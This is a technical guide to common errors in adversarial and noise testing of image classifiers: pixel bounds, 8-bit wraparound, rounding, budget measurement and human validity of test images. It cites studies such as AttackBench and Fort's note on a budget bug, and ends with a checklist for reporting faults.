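Attack software has not always let users set the correct bounds. Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, attacked VGG networks, whose input is an image with 123.68 subtracted from red, 116.779 from green and 103.939 from blue. The attack libraries they used took one lower and one upper limit for all three channels, so the limits were always wrong for at least one channel. Using the lowest minimum and highest maximum of the three channels would let red rise to about 275 and blue fall to about −20 on the original 0–255 scale. Using the highest minimum and lowest maximum would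 keep red above about 20 and blue below about 235.

They therefore ran each attack, undid the normalisation, clipped the result first to the range from 0 to 255 and then to the max-norm budget, and rounded it. This gives valid images, but clipping after a search can remove the changes that fooled the classifier, as it did for $\ell_1$-DeepFool. It is simpler to make normalisation the first step of the classifier. The attack then works on ordinary pixel values, with the same two limits for every channel.

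### 8-bit sums can wrap around

If a sum of 8-bit numbers exceeds 255, many programs continue counting from 0. For example, 250 + 10 becomes 4, so a pixel that should have become slightly lighter turns almost black. Similarly, 5 − 10 becomes 251. NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, does this without a warning when it adds two 8-bit arrays.

The wrapped values all lie in the valid range, so clipping them afterwards does nothing. A budget check also misses them if it subtracts the original from the test image in 8-bit arithmetic, because 4 − 250 wraps to 10, the change the tester intended. The program gets the true difference, −246, only if it converts both images to a wider number type before subtracting.

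Wraparound is easy to see on MNIST. With noise in whole gray levels from −8 to 8, a black pixel gets a negative change 8 times out of 17 and wraps to a value between 248 and 255, which turns about 300 background pixels nearly white in an average digit. In the median ImageNet photograph, very weak noise pushes only about two dozen values out of range, and a person could easily miss them. Each of these values still changes by about 250 gray levels, so the tester is unknowingly testing with salt-and-pepper noise.

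To prevent wrapping, the program can add the noise in floating-point numbers, clip the sum and convert it to 8 bits last.

### Rounding can erase a perturbation or lengthen it

Rounding an image to 8 bits removes any change of less than half a gray level, so the classifier may return the correct label again. Petrov and Hospedales warn of this and argue that comparing attacks by their smallest perturbations sometimes has little practical value, because common image formats cannot store perturbations that small.

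*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, published in August 2026, describes an attack that is meant to raise or lower a model's confidence in its answer without changing the answer. The attack was run on four models and three sets of questions. Of the attacked images, 6.1% were identical to the originals, and rounding caused about 96% of these cases.

An image identical to the original gets the original's score, so including such images makes the attack look slightly weaker. Scoring the unrounded arrays could have attributed effects to the attack that no saved image produces. The 6.1% is not an estimate of how many misclassifications rounding would undo, because the study's attack was not meant to change the answer. The same comparison of files works for any attack, however.

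The study checked the pixel range and the perturbation budget of the saved images. Only the budget check was informative, because an 8-bit file always passes a range check. The largest change was exactly 8 gray levels, as intended, for every combination of model and question set.

Rounding can also take an image over its budget. In the max norm, this cannot happen if the original values and the budget are both whole gray levels. But a budget of 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale is 7.65 gray levels, and a permitted change of 7.6 rounds up to 8. Resizing can cause the same problem if it leaves fractional values in the original. A value of 100.4 can be lowered to 92.4 under a budget of 8, but rounding then takes it to 92, which is 8.4 below the original.

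Under a Euclidean budget, rounding can erase most of a perturbation and still make it longer. Suppose a tester adds Gaussian noise with a Euclidean length of 0.5 to an ImageNet photograph. Spread over 150,528 values, this is a typical change of 0.33 gray levels. Only about 13% of the changes exceed half a level, and rounding turns nearly all of these into changes of one whole level. The other 87% disappear. The length nevertheless rises to

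$$\frac{\sqrt{0.128\times150{,}528}}{255}\approx0.54,$$

which is 9% over the budget. For a CIFAR-10 image the same length of noise means larger changes per value, and rounding adds less than 1%.

A tester can instead round every value towards the original. If the original has whole gray levels, this never makes a change larger, so an image within the budget stays within it in every common norm. However, it also removes every change smaller than one level. In the ImageNet example, only about 350 of the 150,528 values would still differ from the original.

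The file format also matters, because PNG files store 8-bit values exactly while JPEG files alter them to save space. In the vision-language study, saving attacked images as JPEGs at quality 50 removed between a quarter and two thirds of the range over which the attack could move the model's confidence.

### An attack that exceeded its budget twentyfold

Code can enforce the perturbation budget at every step but measure it from the wrong image. Fort (2025) found this error in an attack by Jie Zhang, Florian Tramèr and two co-authors, and describes it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Zhang et al. had reported in November 2024 that the attack reduced a defence's robust accuracy to nearly zero. The defence feeds copies of the image at several resolutions to one network and combines predictions from many of its layers.

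The attack ran projected gradient descent in up to 20 rounds, with a max-norm budget of 8 gray levels. The code correctly limited the change within each round, but each new round started from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. When Fort ran the code, the largest change from the original was 8 gray levels after the first round, about 15.8 after the second, 23.6 after the third and 30.5 after the fourth. After 20 rounds it could reach 160, twenty times the budget. A limit of 160 doesn't restrict a mid-gray pixel at all, because black and white are both less than 160 levels away.

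The attack's creators accepted the finding. Fort quotes a 10 December 2024 email in which Zhang agreed with the assessment, and a public post from two days later in which Tramèr called the error "an unfortunate mistake".

Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with the budget enforced correctly. This figure does not isolate the error's effect, because Fort attacked a much stronger version of the defence than Zhang's group had. Fort is also one of the defence's two inventors. The error itself is not in dispute, and a single comparison between the final image and the original file would have revealed it. In the example Fort prints, the largest difference is 83 gray levels.

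### The same attack in different libraries

A poor implementation can also make an attack too weak, so that it misses faults. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the attacks' inventors' own code. Each implementation was given a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the classifier per image. The score, at most 100%, measures how close an attack comes to the best result that any of the attacks found across a range of perturbation budgets.

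On CIFAR-10 in the $\ell_1$ norm, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the toolbox's use of five random starting points instead of the original's one. The extra starts used up the permitted passes before the attack could try smaller budgets, so a tester with no limit on computing might see a smaller gap.

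A library's version of an attack can be a safer choice than the original code. On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2% in the Euclidean norm and 39.1% in the max norm, while the version in the library AdvLib scored 95.9% and 97%. The two versions use different loss functions by default.

None of the coding errors that Cinà and colleagues describe concerns pixel bounds. They list three that make an attack crash:

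- One attack stops unless every image is misclassified at the start.
- Another fails if an image has a label number equal to the number of classes.
- A third, in Foolbox, stops during projection with an "out-of-bounds" error. In programming, this normally means that the code tried to read past the end of an array, not that a pixel was too bright.

This does not prove that all 102 implementations respect the pixel range. The published algorithm measures the distance between the original and the returned image and counts the passes, but it does not check the range. An attack that left the range could find smaller perturbations and get a better score.

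In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary of the benchmark, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise testers to audit attack code before relying on it. A quick way to check the handling of pixel bounds is to run the attack on an all-black image and an all-white one. Every value then starts at a bound, so code that handles the bounds wrongly will usually produce many invalid values.

### Is the image still recognisable?

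The valid pixel range contains every possible picture, including pure static. An image can therefore pass all the numerical checks and still show nothing recognisable. It can also show something different from the original, in which case the classifier's unexpected answer may be right.

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked 220 people to label images from five programs that generate tests for classifiers. The programs started from images of the digit 5 in MNIST and in SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, and from images of pizza in ImageNet. All the generated images had made a classifier return an unexpected label. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the labels in the task, which is much stricter than requiring pixel values to be in the valid range. Two people judged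 each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which the two disagreed about validity.

| Program | What it changes | MNIST: recognisable | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: recognisable | SVHN: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | pixels | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| DeepXplore | pixels | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| Sinvad | input of a generative network | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | inner layers of a generative network | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
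| DeepJanus | outline of the digit | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

The "label kept" columns count only images that people recognised. DLFuzz adds faint noise to the pixels, and on MNIST nearly all of its results were true misclassifications. On SVHN, which contains house numbers, people also saw a different digit in half of its results, so those were not true misclassifications. Across all five programs, only 38% of the recognisable SVHN images kept their label. On ImageNet, at least 83% kept their label for each of the four programs tested, but there were only 20 images per program.

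The house-number results are the least certain. The photographs are small and often blurred, and the two judges disagreed on about a quarter to a third of the images from each program. Some of the apparent label changes may come from photographs that were hard to read before they were perturbed.

### Can software judge recognisability?

Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images. If the network rebuilds a test image badly, the validator classifies the image as invalid. On average, the validators classified 84% of the generated images as valid, and their classifications matched people's in 78% of cases.

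They did much worse on digits with a grey background. DAIV accepted only 37% of DLFuzz's MNIST images, although the human judges recognised all the images on which they agreed. SelfOracle accepted 85%. Every original MNIST digit has a black background, so a network trained only on these digits treats a faint grey one as unusual. Clipping, redrawing and reflection all brighten a black background, so a validator of this kind could reject noisy digits that people can easily read.

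The comparison with people suggests that an earlier estimate of how many generated tests are invalid is too high. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) introduced the method behind DAIV and applied it to three test generators and eight networks for MNIST and SVHN. The method classified 42% of the tests as invalid on average, and all of those from one generator, DeepConcolic. On DeepXplore's MNIST images, for example, DAIV agreed with people only 11% of the time, mostly because it rejected digits that they recognised.

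Dola and colleagues also found that tests they classified as invalid can inflate coverage, a common measure of how thorough a set of tests is. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test. In a small network with 52 neurons, 100 valid DeepXplore tests activated 36 neurons, a coverage of 0.692. Adding 100 invalid tests raised this to 42 neurons, or 0.808. Across all the networks, generators and four coverage measures, the invalid tests matched or exceeded the coverage of the valid ones in 72% of cases.

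A tester who aims for high coverage therefore has no reason to remove invalid images, and may gain from keeping them. Arrays with out-of-range pixels could also inflate coverage, since they can activate neurons that no real image would. The tester should calculate coverage only after removing both the invalid images and the out-of-range arrays.

Dola and colleagues then built the validator into DeepXplore's search instead of filtering the results afterwards. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN, and cut the average time per valid test from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. Enforcing pixel bounds during a search gives a similar gain, but Dola and colleagues used the same imperfect validator both to guide the search and to check its results.

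### More typical images, but less variety

Programs that generate new pictures can trade variety for recognisability. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied a generative network that turns a list of numbers $w$ into a picture. They moved this input part of the way towards its average $\bar w$:

$$w'=\bar w+\psi\,(w-\bar w).$$

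A value of $\psi=1$ changes nothing, and smaller values give more typical pictures. The method is usually called truncation, but it is unrelated to the truncated noise distributions that redrawing produces.

The study searched for pictures that a classifier gets wrong and asked two people whether each was a valid example of its intended class. On MNIST, the share they accepted rose from 44% without truncation to 80% at $\psi=0.6$, then fell to 68% at $\psi=0.5$. The average visual difference between accepted pictures fell from 0.194 to 0.152 and then to 0.143. On CIFAR-10, the accepted share rose from 52% to 68% and then fell to 64%.

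Each of these percentages comes from only 25 pictures. The rise on MNIST from 11 accepted pictures to 20 is probably real, but the fall from 20 to 17 could easily be chance. Merabishvili and colleagues also lowered $\psi$ separately for each picture, only as far as necessary. This gave 15 accepted pictures from 161 starting points, while the fixed setting of 0.6 gave 20 from 455.

### Labels can change within the usual budget

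Small pixel changes can also alter what people see. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 73.71% accuracy against AutoAttack with a max-norm budget of 8 gray levels. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the classifier misclassified.

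The study counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. It found 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier, for example because the image now seemed to show another animal. The others were mostly too unclear to identify. Excluding all 727 images raises robust accuracy to 79.49%, so the usual score included nearly 6 percentage points of failures that were not clearly faults.

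The people also labelled the unaltered versions of the same images and were about 25 percentage points more accurate on them, so the photographs were not simply hard to recognise. The exact share of invalid images is less certain, because there were only three human judges and all of them worked on the study. The share may also be lower for ordinary classifiers, because Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

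Fort describes a similar effect with attacks that stayed within the perturbation budget. At a lecture, most of the audience took an altered picture of a house for a road and an altered picture of the sea for a mountain. The audience saw only these two examples and chose from a short list of labels, so this shows that such attacks can change how people label an image, but not how often they do.

### Steps before reporting a fault

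The following checks cover the errors above:

1. Run the test code with a perturbation of zero and confirm that the image does not change. Then check the range of each perturbed array before converting it to 8 bits, with any normalisation undone.
2. Save the test image and the original at the same size, in a lossless format such as PNG. Keep the files as well as the code. In the vision-language study, running the attack again on three of the four models could give a different image even with the same random seed.
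3. Reload both files and run the classifier on them. The original should get the correct label and the test image a wrong one. Count the failures that disappeared on saving.
4. Convert both images to a wide number type, subtract them and measure the difference in the stated norm. Count the test images that are over budget and those identical to the original.
5. Show a sample of the failures to people who do not know the classifier's answer. Mix in unaltered images, so that pictures that were always hard to read do not count as label changes.

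The report should then name the remedy and say when it was applied, because projecting onto the Euclidean ball and then clipping is a different test from clipping first. The share of values that clipping altered has to be computed from the samples before clipping, since a pixel at 255 in the saved file may have been 255 in the original image. For photographs, the median and highest shares per image are more useful than the average, because a few overexposed pictures can account for most of the clipping. If the tester rejected samples, the report should give the share rejected and the number of images with no accepted samples.

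A description of a noise test on MNIST can be this short: "We added independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale. We clipped each value to that scale, rounded it to 8 bits and then normalised it. Clipping changed about 40% of the values, and we rejected no samples."
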